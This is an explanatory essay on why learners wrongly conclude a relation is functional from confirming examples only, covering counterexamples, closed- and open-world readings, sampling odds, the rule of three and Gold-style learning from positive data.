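# How learners wrongly conclude that a relation is functional when they see only confirming examples

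## What is a functional relation, and what would show that a relation is not one?

In logic and database theory, a relation is a set of tuples, or ordered lists of values. For example, "works for" is the set of all pairs (person, employer) in which the person works for the employer. A relation is functional if each input value occurs with only one output value. "Was born on" is functional because each person has only one date of birth. "Speaks" is not functional, since a person can speak several languages.

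A learner, human or machine, often has to infer from examples which relations are functional. Someone who has memorised the capitals of France, Japan and Kenya may well conclude that every country has exactly one capital, but South Africa has three. In *Identifying Functional Relations in Web Text*, Lin, Mausam and Etzioni (2010) borrow an example from earlier work on contradiction detection, in which one sentence gives Virginia as George Washington's birthplace and another gives Texas. The two sentences conflict only for a reader who knows that a person has one state of birth. A reader who wrongly assumes that a relation is functional can mistake two true sentences for a contradiction.

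### The definition, on a small table

Suppose a learner has these four tuples of "works for":

| Person | Employer |
|---|---|
| Amara | City Hospital |
| Bruno | Harbour Bank |
| Chen | City Hospital |
| Dalia | Oak School |

Write R(x, y) for "x works for y". The relation R is functional when, for all x, y and z:

if R(x, y) and R(x, z), then y = z.

The formula allows at most one output per input, so a person without a job, who appears in no tuple, doesn't violate it. The formula also applies in only one direction. The table is functional from person to employer, but not from employer to person, because City Hospital employs both Amara and Chen.

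Database theorists state the same property for the columns of a table. A functional dependency X→Y holds when any two rows that agree on the columns X also agree on the columns Y, where X may consist of several columns. In *Database dependency discovery*, Flach and Savnik say that two rows violate X→Y if they agree on X and differ on Y, and they call such a pair witnesses.

Now Bruno takes an evening job, which adds the row (Bruno, Evening College) to the table. If x is Bruno and y and z are his two employers, the formula requires Harbour Bank and Evening College to be the same. They aren't, so the relation is not functional, and no further data about Amara, Chen or Dalia can change that. Flach (1990) notes in *Inductive characterisation of database relations* that two such rows are always enough to show that a relation is not functional.

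### Counterexamples are not negative examples

A counterexample to functionality is a pair of true tuples with the same input and different outputs. Neither tuple is a counterexample by itself. If the learner had seen (Bruno, Evening College) without the other tuple, it would have been one more confirming example, since it is true and consistent with the claim.

A negative example is different, although the two are easy to confuse. It is a statement labelled as false. The term is common in inductive logic programming, the branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples and background facts. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2022) illustrates it with a program that has to learn who is happy. The program receives one positive example, that Alice is happy, and three negative ones, the statements that Bob, Claire and Dave are happy, each labelled false.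 For the employer table, a negative example would be the tuple (Amara, Harbour Bank) with the label "false".

That label cannot count against functionality, because the formula excludes only certain combinations of true tuples. If anything, the label fits the claim, since a person with one employer doesn't work for the others. Enough negative examples could prove the claim for a single person. If every employer on a complete list except City Hospital is marked false for Amara, then City Hospital is the only employer she can have. To refute the claim, a learner needs a second true tuple for the same person and doesn't need any negative labels.

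Two rows can violate a functional dependency on their own, whatever else the table contains. Flach and Savnik illustrate this special feature by comparing functional dependencies with a weaker property, the multivalued dependency. In their example timetable, a computer science course and an AI course both meet on Wednesdays. A multivalued dependency from weekday to date means that all courses that meet on the same weekday meet on the same dates. If computer science has a lecture on Wednesday, September 7 and AI has one on Wednesday, December 7, then computer science must also have one on December 7. Refuting this dependency requires two lectures that took place and the knowledge that a third did not. Flach and Savnik call the missing row a negative witness.

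### A claim that no row has tested

Deleting rows from a table can remove a counterexample but never create one. Flach and Savnik therefore point out that if a table satisfies a functional dependency, any part of it does too. A sample of true tuples from a functional relation always looks functional, but a sample from a non-functional relation may look functional too if it happens to include only one output for each input.

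Flach observes that an empty table and a table with a single row satisfy every functional dependency. The original employer table has four rows and so six pairs of rows, but none of these pairs tests the dependency Person→Employer, because only a pair that shares a person could. A table of ten thousand people with one row each has 49,995,000 pairs, and none of them tests it either. If the employer column instead listed "a language this person speaks", still with one row per person, speaking a language would look functional too.

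Flach's example is a table with four rows and three columns, A, B and C. It satisfies A→B, A→C and B→C. All the values of A differ, so no pair of rows tests A→B or A→C. One value of B occurs twice, both times with the same value of C, so one pair of rows tests B→C and agrees with it. The resulting list of dependencies doesn't show which of them were tested.

A relation with only two columns is a set of pairs and holds each pair once, so two reports that Chen works at City Hospital become one tuple. A repeated input is therefore always a counterexample to the claim that the relation is functional, and a relation without counterexamples has no repeated inputs. Whether the tuples test that claim depends on how someone gathered them. If a surveyor asked all four people to name every employer they had, four single answers are evidence for it. If the form had only one box for "employer", no answer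 could have counted against it.

### What a missing row means

The table has no row (Amara, Harbour Bank). Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two ways to interpret a missing row. Under the closed-world assumption, a tuple is false if the data neither contain nor imply it, whereas its truth is unknown under the open-world assumption.

Reiter's example has four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The data record that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If we ask who does not teach B, the answer under the closed-world assumption is c and d. Under the open-world assumption the question has no answers, because nothing in the data rules out c or d teaching B. Someone would first have to list the eight teacher-student pairs that are false.

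Reiter's table contains a counterexample to functionality, because teacher a has two students. The counterexample holds whether the table is read as closed or open, since both pairs are recorded as true. The lack of a counterexample is much weaker evidence, because what it shows depends on the reading. If the original employer table is closed, so that any pair not listed is false, it proves that Amara, Bruno, Chen and Dalia have one employer each, but if it is open, any of them could have a second employer that isn't listed.

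Reiter said that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. That is reasonable for an airline's timetable. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, the flight doesn't connect them. It is often unreasonable for general collections of facts. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that Freebase, a large collaborative knowledge base of the time, lacked a place of birth for 71% of the people in it, although everyone has one. When gaps are that common, the lack of a recorded second employer is weak evidence that a person has only one.

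Many systems take a middle course, the partial completeness assumption. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) defines it as the assumption that if the data record at least one object for a subject and predicate, they record all of them. It can also be called output completeness, because the data are assumed to list every correct output for each input they contain. A program that uses this assumption will infer from Dalia's row that Oak School is her only employer, but will infer nothing about a person who has no row. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) points out that the assumption suits functional relations especially well, because once one output is known there is no other to find. That argument infers completeness from functionality, and reversing it would be circular. If a program treats everyone's single recorded employer as their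 only one, it has assumed that the relation is functional, so the table can't then be evidence that it is.

### Too few tuples, or too many

Flach separates two uses of a dependency found in data. It can describe the existing rows, in which case it is true and a database can safely use it to answer questions about those rows. It can also serve as a law for future rows, but Flach holds that no such generalisation can be logically justified, because it goes from observed data to unseen data. The learner that concludes "everyone has one employer" from the four original rows overgeneralises in this sense, by extending to all inputs a law that holds for the inputs it has met.

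The word "overgeneralises" can confuse here, because a law that is too general allows too few tuples. Once the learner accepts the law, (Bruno, Harbour Bank) rules out every other tuple that begins with Bruno, including the true one. A program might reject his evening job as a data error. Or, since the formula ends in an equation, it might infer that Harbour Bank and Evening College are two names for one institution. This second error is plausible, because Lin and colleagues list synonym matching among the tasks for which earlier work had used functionality.

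An overgeneral rule errs in the opposite direction and accepts false tuples. *Relational Learning*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a trading agent that must learn which holiday resorts Joe likes. The agent starts from the hypothesis that Joe likes everything. This implies every positive example, and any further resorts that Joe likes would also agree with it. A negative example, a resort that Joe dislikes, forces the agent to narrow the hypothesis towards something like "resorts near sandy beaches". The equivalent rule for the employer table is that everyone works for every employer. It accepts all five rows, including Bruno's evening job, but also many false tuples.

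Cropper and Dumančić call one program more general than another when it entails all the other's logical consequences. "Joe likes everything" is the most general rule possible about what Joe likes. The functional law doesn't fit on this scale in the same way, because it generates no employment tuples and only restricts which ones can be true together. Flach and Savnik accordingly class the discovery of dependencies as non-classificatory induction, which searches for properties of the data. Ordinary concept learning instead looks for a definition that separates positive examples from negative ones.

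The two errors also need different remedies. More true tuples can expose a false functional law if they include a second output for an input already in the data. An overgeneral rule will usually fit any further true tuples, so the learner needs negative examples or a substitute, such as a preference for narrower hypotheses.

### One employer when, and one birthplace of what kind?

Whether two rows form a counterexample also depends on which relation is in question. Suppose Chen taught at Oak School in 2021 and moved to City Hospital at the start of 2022. If the relation is "has worked for at some time", Chen has two outputs and the relation is not functional. If we add a column for the year and test the dependency {Person, Year}→Employer, Chen's rows don't violate it because their years differ. Bruno's rows still violate it because Bruno held two jobs at once in the same year.

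Adding columns to the left side can make a failed dependency hold, and it never breaks one that already holds. But with enough columns (person, year, day, hour), no two rows agree on the whole left side, so the dependency again holds without being tested.

Verb tense can hide the same issue. Lin and colleagues criticise an earlier method that looked for number phrases after a verb. It labelled "lived in" non-functional and "lives in" functional, since people rarely write that someone lives in many cities. They count this as an error because they take both phrases to express one relation. That seems right if the relation ignores time, but the different labels reflect a real difference if the relation is residence at a given moment.

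Whether a relation is functional can also depend on the type of its output. George Washington was born in Virginia, in America and in 1732, and these outputs don't conflict because they have different types. Once the type is fixed, "was born in" is functional, since a person has only one state, one country or one year of birth. Lin and colleagues point out that "published in" is functional when the output is a year but not when it is a language, since a book can appear in many languages. They call this typed functionality.

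In a counterexample, the outputs must also be different things, not just different names for the same thing. "Virginia" and "the British colony of Virginia", for example, name the same place. If Bruno's second row had read "the bank on Harbour Street", it might not have been a counterexample, because that could be another name for the output in the first row.

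## How often will a sample contain no counterexample?

Suppose that "works for" covers 1,000 people, of whom 900 have one employer and 100 have two. That makes 900 + 200 = 1,100 true facts. The relation is not functional, but a learner who draws some of these facts at random may never meet the same person twice, and we can work out how often that happens. (Assume that the facts contain no errors, since a mistyped name can create a false counterexample.)

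### Drawing facts at random

The full set contains exactly 100 counterexamples, one for each person with two jobs. Take Bruno, who works for a bank and a college. If the learner draws n facts without replacement, the bank job is among them with probability n/1100. Given that it is, the other n − 1 draws come from the remaining 1,099 facts and include the college job with probability (n − 1)/1099. The product is the chance of seeing Bruno's counterexample. The other 99 people have the same chance, so the expected number of counterexamples is

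E = 100 · n(n − 1) / (1100 · 1099).

Each counterexample is unlikely to appear in the sample, and whether one person's appears hardly affects whether another's does. The number that appear therefore roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual approximation for counts of rare events, and the chance of seeing none is about e^(−E), where E is the expected number of counterexamples in the sample.

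| Facts drawn | Share of all facts | Expected counterexamples | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5% | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| 110 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 220 | 20% | 3.99 | 0.02 |

The expected number of counterexamples in a sample grows with the square of the sampled fraction, because each counterexample consists of two particular facts. A learner who has a tenth of the facts has about a 1% chance (a tenth of a tenth) of having both of Bruno's. Doubling the sample doubles the chance of having each fact, so it quadruples the expected number of counterexamples.

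The sample also makes second jobs look rarer than they are. Among the people sampled, the share with two recorded employers averages about 0.45% for 55 facts, 0.9% for 110 and 1.8% for 220, although the true share is 10%. The estimate from a small sample is therefore biased downward as well as imprecise. In *Discovering Reliable Approximate Functional Dependencies*, Mandros, Boley and Vreeken (2017) set out to remove this kind of bias by measuring the strength of a dependency in a way that doesn't depend on sample size. Ordinary sample-size formulas don't help much here because they suit properties of single rows, whereas a dependency is a property of the whole data set (*Discovery of Approximate Differential Dependencies*, 2013).

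The calculation is a version of the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday because they form 253 pairs. In *Towards Better Bounds for Finding Quasi-Identifiers*, Hildebrant, Le and colleagues (2022) apply it to the search for keys, which are sets of columns on which no two rows agree. In a table of distinct (person, employer) facts, the person column is a key exactly when the relation is functional, so a test for keys can also test whether the relation is functional.

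An earlier method by Motwani and Xu drew pairs of rows and compared the two rows in each pair. If a share ε of all pairs agree on the columns under test, finding such a pair takes a number of draws proportional to 1/ε. Hildebrant and colleagues instead draw single rows and compare every row with every other, which takes a number of rows proportional to 1/√ε. In the employer example, 100 of the 604,450 possible pairs are counterexamples, or about one in 6,000. A learner who draws pairs separately needs about 18,100 pairs for a 95% chance of finding a counterexample. A learner who draws single facts and compares them all needs about 190 facts for the same chance, since 190 facts form 17,955 pairs.

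The chance of seeing no counterexamples depends on more than their expected number. Suppose that 1,085 people have one employer each and one person has 15. There are again 1,100 facts, and that person's jobs form 105 counterexample pairs, so 110 random facts contain about one on average, as before. But the chance of seeing none rises from 0.37 to 0.55, because any sample with at most one of the 15 facts misses all 105 pairs. This is partly why the proof by Hildebrant and colleagues was hard. They had to identify the worst way of distributing the repeats and show that their sample size was still enough.

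### Drawing people at random

A surveyor could instead pick people at random and ask each one to name all their employers. Each person has a 0.9 chance of naming only one, so the chance that k people reveal no counterexample is about 0.9^k, which falls below 5% at k = 29. The surveyor collects about 32 facts, whereas a learner who draws facts at random needs 190.

The gap widens as the population grows. In a city of 100,000 people with the same proportions, 29 people are still enough, but the learner who draws random facts needs about 1,900 of them. Because the city has 100 times as many counterexamples, this learner can sample a tenth of the fraction needed before. But the city also has 100 times as many facts, so the smaller fraction still amounts to ten times as many facts.

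All this assumes that people answer completely. If people with a second job mention it only half the time, each interview has a 5% chance of revealing a counterexample instead of 10%, and the surveyor needs to interview 59 people. Query algorithms address the separate question of whether a learner can ask such questions at all.

### The rule of three

In practice nobody knows the violation rate in advance. The surveyor has checked k people, found no violation and wants to know how high the rate could still be. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explains a simple answer to surgeons, following the statistician Hanley. If a share p of people violate functionality, k independent checks all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^k. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time:

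p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good for k above 30 and not bad below that. For k = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact value is 14%. If 300 people each name a single employer, the 95% upper bound on the share of people with two employers is about 1%.

Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk of such an outcome ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100 across the series. A small series with no such outcomes is therefore very weak evidence that the operation is safe, and a small survey in which everyone names one employer is equally weak evidence that the relation is functional.

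The rule assumes that the checks are independent and that the people checked are a random sample of those the conclusion is about. Twenty-nine colleagues from one hospital that forbids second jobs would satisfy neither condition. The rule also assumes that each check would have found a violation if there was one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were and how many patients the researchers studied before interpreting a report of zero events. *Missing data as data* adds the assumption that people report truthfully, which can easily be false in a survey about jobs if some employers forbid second jobs.

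The easiest mistake is to count facts as checks. A learner with 55 random facts and no repeated person might put k = 55 into the rule and conclude that at most 5.5% of people have a second employer. In the example the true figure is 10%, and a sample of 55 facts with no repeated person occurs 78% of the time, so this 95% bound would be wrong in most samples. The facts show one employer for each of 55 people but don't show that any of them lacks another. From such a sample, we can't even rule out at the usual 5% level that everyone has two employers. If 550 people had two each, there would again be 1,100 facts, and a random sample of 55 would contain no repeated person about a quarter of the time.

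The figure 3/k is also not an estimate of the violation rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that drug-safety guidance uses the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that no trial participant had, which can make them look more common than they are.

### Collecting one output per input

A larger sample makes a counterexample more likely only if the collection method can record more than one output for each input. The form with one box for "employer" can't. If all 1,000 people fill it in, the 100 people with two jobs each enter one of them, and the table has 1,000 rows and no repeated person. The chance of seeing a counterexample is zero, and it would still be zero with a million people.

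The form loses 100 of the 1,100 facts, or about 9%. It loses one fact from each of the 100 counterexamples, so none remain. If a clerk had instead lost 100 facts at random, about 83 counterexamples would remain. A learner who knows only that the table contains about 91% of the facts can't tell which of these losses occurred.

Deduplication has the same effect when a program keeps only the newer of two rows for the same person. In image data sets, annotators often choose one label per picture. If a photograph shows a dog and a ball and the annotator enters only "dog", the relation between pictures and the objects they show will look functional, however many pictures the annotators label.

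Less complete filters have intermediate effects. If people write about a person's main job ten times as often as the evening job, and the learner's 110 facts come from such writing, the expected number of counterexamples drops from about 1 to 0.12, and the chance of seeing none rises from 0.37 to 0.89. Comparing tables from separate sources can recover some of the missing counterexamples. If everyone fills in a second one-box form, and the 100 people with two jobs choose at random which job to enter each time, about 50 of them will give different answers on the two forms.

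### What a clean sample is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a common measure of the evidence in these cases. Suppose one hypothesis is that the relation is functional, and the other is that one person in ten has two employers. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean sample, one with no counterexamples, under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A functional relation always produces a clean sample, so the first probability is 1, and the ratio is 1 divided by the chance of missing every counterexample under the second hypothesis. Multiplying the odds before the data by this ratio gives the odds after it.

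| How the data were collected | Chance of a clean sample if 10% have two employers | Likelihood ratio | Probability of functionality, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 random facts | 0.37 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 29 random people, all employers | 0.047 | 21 | 96% |
| 1,000 people, one-box form | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The thousand forms do not change the probability. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, states that failing to find evidence for a hypothesis counts against it only if the evidence was more likely to turn up had the hypothesis been true. Finding no bear tracks around a cabin normally suggests that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying there covers up any tracks, or if nobody looks for them, finding none is just as likely with a bear as without one and shows nothing. The one-box form hides second employers just as the friend hides tracks.

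In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer says the probabilistic view requires that finding the evidence be highly expected, and objects that paleoscientists often argue from missing evidence they had no strong expectation of finding. A likelihood ratio can be used without meeting that requirement. Fifty-five random facts with no counterexample have a ratio of 1.3, which is very weak evidence that the relation is functional. Brewer proposes that arguments from missing evidence are justified because they give researchers a framework for investigating related auxiliary hypotheses. An employer table with no counterexamples could serve that purpose by prompting someone to check what the form looked like.

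The ratio also depends heavily on the alternative. If only 1% of people have two employers, 29 complete interviews will contain no counterexample 75% of the time, and the ratio falls from 21 to 1.3. The interviews are good evidence against a violation rate of 10% but do little to help distinguish a functional relation from a nearly functional one. The surveyor has to interview 299 people to get a ratio of 20 against the 1% alternative.

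Instead of choosing a single alternative rate, one could spread the probability evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. The ratio after k clean interviews is then k + 1, or 30 for 29 people. But this favors functionality by comparing it with an implausible alternative, which puts half its probability on rates above 50%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to even priors for this reason. In their example, none of 167 patients has a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for X-rays. The rule of three and an even prior both give a 95% upper bound of about 1.8% on the reaction rate. A prior based on the older agent, which harmed 0.15% of patients, gives 0.11%. Priors that statisticians regard as uninformative also give very different results when the count is zero, so Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what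 one already knows.

*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* distinguishes concluding that an event is possible but hasn't happened yet from concluding that it never happens. An even prior over violation rates gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, and no amount of clean data can raise it. To be able to conclude that a relation is functional, a learner has to give that hypothesis some probability of its own at the start, such as the 50% used in the table. How much is reasonable depends on the relation. Someone who knows that second jobs are common might start at 1%, and 29 clean interviews would then raise the probability to only 18%.

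People seem to take the collection method into account when they know it. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, asked 225 online participants to judge which rocks on a fictional planet contained a valuable substance. Everyone saw the same small rocks, all of which contained it. One group learned that the robot collecting the rocks had a claw that could hold only small ones. The other group learned that the robot collected the first rocks that a camera showed to contain the substance, so large ones could have appeared. After two rocks, the groups gave similar answers. After six rocks, and again after twelve, the camera group thought it less likely than the claw group did that large rocks contained the substance. A Bayesian would judge the same way, because the absence of large rocks is stronger evidence in a larger sample.

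In a later experiment with 789 participants, Hayes and colleagues told some people that large rocks were rare. The absence of large rocks from a sample should then mean less, and the difference between the claw and camera groups should shrink, but the results did not clearly show that it did. The participants also had to pass a quiz on how the robot chose its rocks before they could begin, whereas a learner that receives only the finished employer table isn't told how its rows were chosen.

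## What can be learned in principle from positive examples alone?

A small sample can miss second jobs by chance, and a form with only one box for a job leaves no room to record them. Suppose instead that a learner receives an endless, unfiltered stream of true tuples in which every true tuple eventually appears. What could it infer from this stream if nobody ever tells it that a tuple is false?

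In 1967, E. Mark Gold made this question precise with a model called identification in the limit. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) survey the model and the work that followed in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*. The target in the model is called a "language" because Gold was partly interested in how children learn to speak. But he treated a language as a set of strings, and a set of tuples works just as well.

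The learner knows in advance a class of possible targets. It reads a text, which is an endless sequence that contains every member of the target and nothing else, in any order and with any repetitions. After each example the learner guesses a set. It identifies the target if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess. To identify the class, it must do this for every target in the class and every text for that target. (If the class contained only one set, the learner could name it without looking at the examples.)

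### A nested family that no learner can identify

Suppose City Hospital numbers its staff badges 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the learner has to work out which numbers exist. The target is Lₙ = {1, …, n} if the hospital stopped at some number n, or L∞, the set of all positive whole numbers, if the numbering goes on forever.

A learner could guess that the highest number seen so far is the last. If the hospital stopped, the learner eventually guesses correctly, but if the hospital never stops, every guess is wrong. A learner could instead always guess L∞, which is right if the hospital never stops. If the hospital stopped, that guess is wrong, but the learner will never see a badge that contradicts it, because every number in L₅ is also in L∞.

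No cleverer strategy works either. Suppose an opponent chooses the examples and shows badge 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses L₁. The learner must eventually do so to succeed on L₁, since 1, 1, 1, … is a text for L₁. The opponent then shows badge 2 until the learner guesses L₂, then badge 3, and so on. If at some stage n the learner never guesses Lₙ, the opponent shows badge n forever, and the learner fails on Lₙ. Otherwise, every badge number eventually appears, so the stream is a text for L∞, but the learner changes its guess infinitely often and therefore fails on L∞.

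Gold's theorem shows that if a class contains all finite sets and at least one infinite set, no learner can identify it from positive examples alone. This is because an opponent can reveal the members of the infinite set one at a time, waiting each time for the learner to guess the finite set shown so far. Neither the regular languages (those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise) nor the larger class of context-free languages can therefore be identified in this way.

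Negative examples remove the difficulty. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates Gold's companion result that every countable class is identifiable if the stream eventually shows every string, labeled as a member or non-member. The learner lists the hypotheses and always guesses the first one that fits the labels so far. Any wrong hypothesis listed before the target disagrees with it about some string, and that string's label eventually rules the hypothesis out. If the hospital stopped at 5, the label "6 is not a badge" eliminates L∞.

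### Tell-tales and the smallest fitting guess

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which positive examples are enough. Each set L in the class needs a tell-tale, which is a finite subset T of L such that no set L′ in the class satisfies

T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

Once the learner has seen all of T, no proper subset of L in the class can contain all the examples. In the badge family, {n} is a tell-tale for Lₙ because every smaller set lacks n. L∞ has no tell-tale, because any finite set of badge numbers has a largest member m and so fits inside Lₘ, which is smaller than L∞. If we remove L∞ from the family, a learner succeeds by always guessing Lₘ, where m is the highest number it has seen so far.

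This form of the condition leaves aside what a computer can do. Lange and colleagues explain that a learning program also needs a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale, although the program doesn't need to know when the list is complete. If tell-tales exist but no procedure can list them, a program can still eventually make only correct guesses, but it may switch forever between different descriptions of the same set.

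The condition suggests the subset principle, under which the learner guesses the smallest set in the class that fits the examples so far. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes Angluin's algorithm for finite classes, which follows this principle. The algorithm sorts the sets so that each one comes before any larger set that contains it, then always guesses the first set that includes every example so far. Suppose Joe likes either all resorts near sandy beaches, all resorts on the coast, or all resorts. The algorithm starts with resorts near sandy beaches, and if Joe likes one on a rocky coast, it moves on to all resorts on the coast.

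The guess only moves forward through the list, and it can't pass the target, because the target fits every example. So it must eventually stop. The set where it stops contains the whole target, because any missing member would eventually have appeared and moved the guess on. That set can't be larger than the target, because larger sets come later in the list, so the final guess is the target.

A learner that begins with "Joe likes all resorts" can get stuck with an overgeneral rule, as the trading agent would without negative examples. But Lange and colleagues show that overgeneral guesses are sometimes unavoidable. In one class, each computer program has its own infinite set. If the program halts, the class also contains finite parts of that set, and the largest part grows with the number of steps the program takes. A learner that never overgeneralises can guess the infinite set only when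 the examples no longer fit into any finite part. One could then tell from that guess whether the program can still halt, which no algorithm can work out for every program. A learner that may overgeneralise temporarily can still identify the class.

### Functionality in the limit

It is easier to learn whether a relation is functional than to identify the relation. A learner can answer "functional" until it has seen two tuples with the same input but different outputs, and "not functional" from then on. Its answers are always right if the relation is functional, and otherwise become right after finitely many steps, when both tuples of some such pair have appeared. The learner changes its answer at most once and doesn't need to know which relations are possible. If the relation could be any finite or infinite set of tuples, Gold's theorem implies that no learner can identify it, but this learner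 still ends up with the right answer about functionality.

If the relation is functional, however, the learner never finds out that its answer is final, because the next tuple could always be a second job. There is also no limit on how long a wrong answer can last. If the 1,000 people in the employer example each report one job before any of the 100 second jobs arrive, the learner's first 1,000 answers are wrong. If each of those early reports arrives a thousand times, the first million answers are wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, calls this kind of evidence one-sided because it eventually refutes wrong hypotheses but never confirms the right one. Zhao's other example is program testing, in which a failed test proves that there is a bug but no number of passed tests proves that there isn't.

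A learner can thus be right even though the data haven't ruled out the alternatives. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each positive whole number and is either 0 everywhere or 1 at exactly one number. If the function is 0 everywhere, a learner that guesses "0 everywhere" until it sees a 1 is right from the start. But however many zeros it has seen, a 1 could still come later. The learner succeeds because it tries the correct hypothesis first, and a learner that starts with "functional" succeeds on functional relations for the same reason.

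Yang and colleagues prove that if there are infinitely many possible examples and more than two hypotheses, no fixed number of steps is enough to guarantee learning for every order in which the examples might arrive, even when they are labelled.

### Claims that need negative examples

Functionality has an advantage over many other claims, because no later tuple can undo a violation of it. The claim that the relation "has written to" is symmetric lacks this advantage. Symmetry means that whenever x has written to y, y has also written to x. If the learner has seen a letter from person 1 to person 2 but no reply, symmetry is not yet refuted, because the reply may still turn up.

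An opponent can exploit this if the relation may be infinite. The opponent shows the letter from person 1 to person 2 until the learner answers "not symmetric", which it must eventually do because there may be no other letter. Then the opponent shows the reply until the learner answers "symmetric", continues with a letter from person 3 to person 4, and so on. Every letter eventually gets a reply, but the learner changes its answer infinitely often.

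With labelled examples, the learner can answer "symmetric" until it sees a letter labelled true and its reply labelled false. The multivalued dependency in Flach and Savnik's timetable is the same type of claim.

### Streams that stop or leave tuples out

Gold's model guarantees that every true tuple will appear, but real data may omit some. If the stream stops after 110 random facts from the employer example, the learner is left with its current answer, which has a 37% chance of being wrong.

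A selective stream causes a different problem. If new people keep filling in the one-box form forever, one form each, the forms are a complete text for a different relation, "wrote this in the employer box". That relation is functional, so the learner's rule is sound and gives the right answer about the forms at every step. The learner is still wrong about jobs at every step, because it treats the two relations as the same.

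### When two examples are enough

Sometimes two positive examples identify a function exactly. Suppose a plumber charges a fixed fee plus an hourly rate. One customer paid 50 euros for two hours and another paid 95 euros for five. The rate must be 15 euros and the fee 20, which determines the price of every other job. Infinitely many combinations of fee and rate are possible, but two different lines share at most one point, so only one line passes through both examples. Yang and colleagues note that a fixed number of positive examples alone can be enough even for an infinite class, depending on how much the possible targets overlap.

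The learner knew before the first receipt that the price was a function of the hours, so it did not infer this from the two confirming examples. The receipts show which function it is, but they do not test whether the price depends on the hours alone. If the plumber charges double on Sundays, a two-hour job can also cost 100 euros, and the learner cannot tell this from either receipt.

### Examples drawn at random

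In Gold's model, an opponent can present the examples in the worst possible order. In 1996 Stephen Muggleton, who worked on inductive logic programming, replied with a Bayesian model in which the target comes from a known prior distribution and the examples are independent random draws from the target. He proved that, under these assumptions, a learner can learn logic programs from positive examples alone with an expected error as small as desired. His upper bound on that error is only slightly worse than the bound for a mixture of positive and negative examples.

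Random draws help because they make missing examples informative. Suppose a hospital has issued either 10 badges or 100, and the learner sees badges 4, 9 and 2. Both hypotheses fit, but if there are 100 badges and each is equally likely to appear, the chance that three draws are all 10 or lower is 1 in 1,000. The examples therefore favour 10 badges by 1,000 to 1, though they don't rule out 100. As with the one-box form, this evidence disappears if the reports could only have included low numbers.

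Muggleton's guarantee is also weaker than the one Gold required. The expected error is an average over the prior, so the learner may do badly on targets with low prior probability. Even when the error is small, the learner can be wrong about whether a relation is functional. If one person in a million has a second employer, a program that gives everyone a single employer makes very few mistakes, but the relation is still not functional.

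*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) keeps the random draws but drops the prior. The learner must reach any chosen accuracy with high probability, and the number of positive examples it needs must not depend on the target or the distribution. The test includes non-members, so the learner can't accept everything. The safest guess is the closure of the sample, the set of points that belong to every hypothesis containing the examples. These points must all lie in the target. If the hypotheses are upright rectangles, the closure is the smallest one that contains the examples.

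If the learner may answer with any set, positive examples are enough exactly when the finite intersections of hypotheses have finite VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class of sets is the size of the largest group of points that those sets can split into inside and outside points in every possible way. Half-planes cannot be learned from positive examples alone, because their finite intersections include all convex polygons, and however many points lie on a circle, any subset of them can be enclosed by a convex polygon that excludes the rest. Half-planes can be learned from examples labelled positive or negative.

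Ben-David and colleagues then require the learner to answer with a hypothesis from the class. They prove that learning is possible under this requirement exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and meets a second condition. For every tolerance η, there must be a number M such that any finite sample that fits the class has a list of M hypotheses that all fit it, with no point outside the closure belonging to more than a fraction η of them. A learner that picks from this list at random wrongly accepts any particular point with probability at most η.

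Suppose Amara has exactly two employers, one of them is City Hospital, and every shift in the sample was at the hospital. The learner has to name a second employer. If it uses a fixed rule, the test may concentrate on the employer it wrongly names. If it picks one of 100 employers at random, it names any particular one at most 1% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues show that for some classes a randomised learner of this kind succeeds but no deterministic one does.

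### Asking for less than the whole target

In 2024 Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task from identifying the target to generating members of it. The learner only has to produce, from some point on, members that haven't yet appeared. Flammarion and colleagues report that this is possible for every countable class if the learner can ask whether any given set in the class contains a given string. Li and colleagues add the condition that every set in the class is infinite.

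Suppose the hospital either issued every badge number or skipped exactly one. No learner can identify this class, because any finite set of badges fits many of the sets with one number missing, so the complete set has no tell-tale. But a generator that always names the second-lowest number it hasn't seen will eventually name only real badges. If the hospital skipped 13, then 13 eventually becomes the lowest unseen number and stays there, so the second-lowest is a real badge. If it skipped nothing, every number is a real badge.

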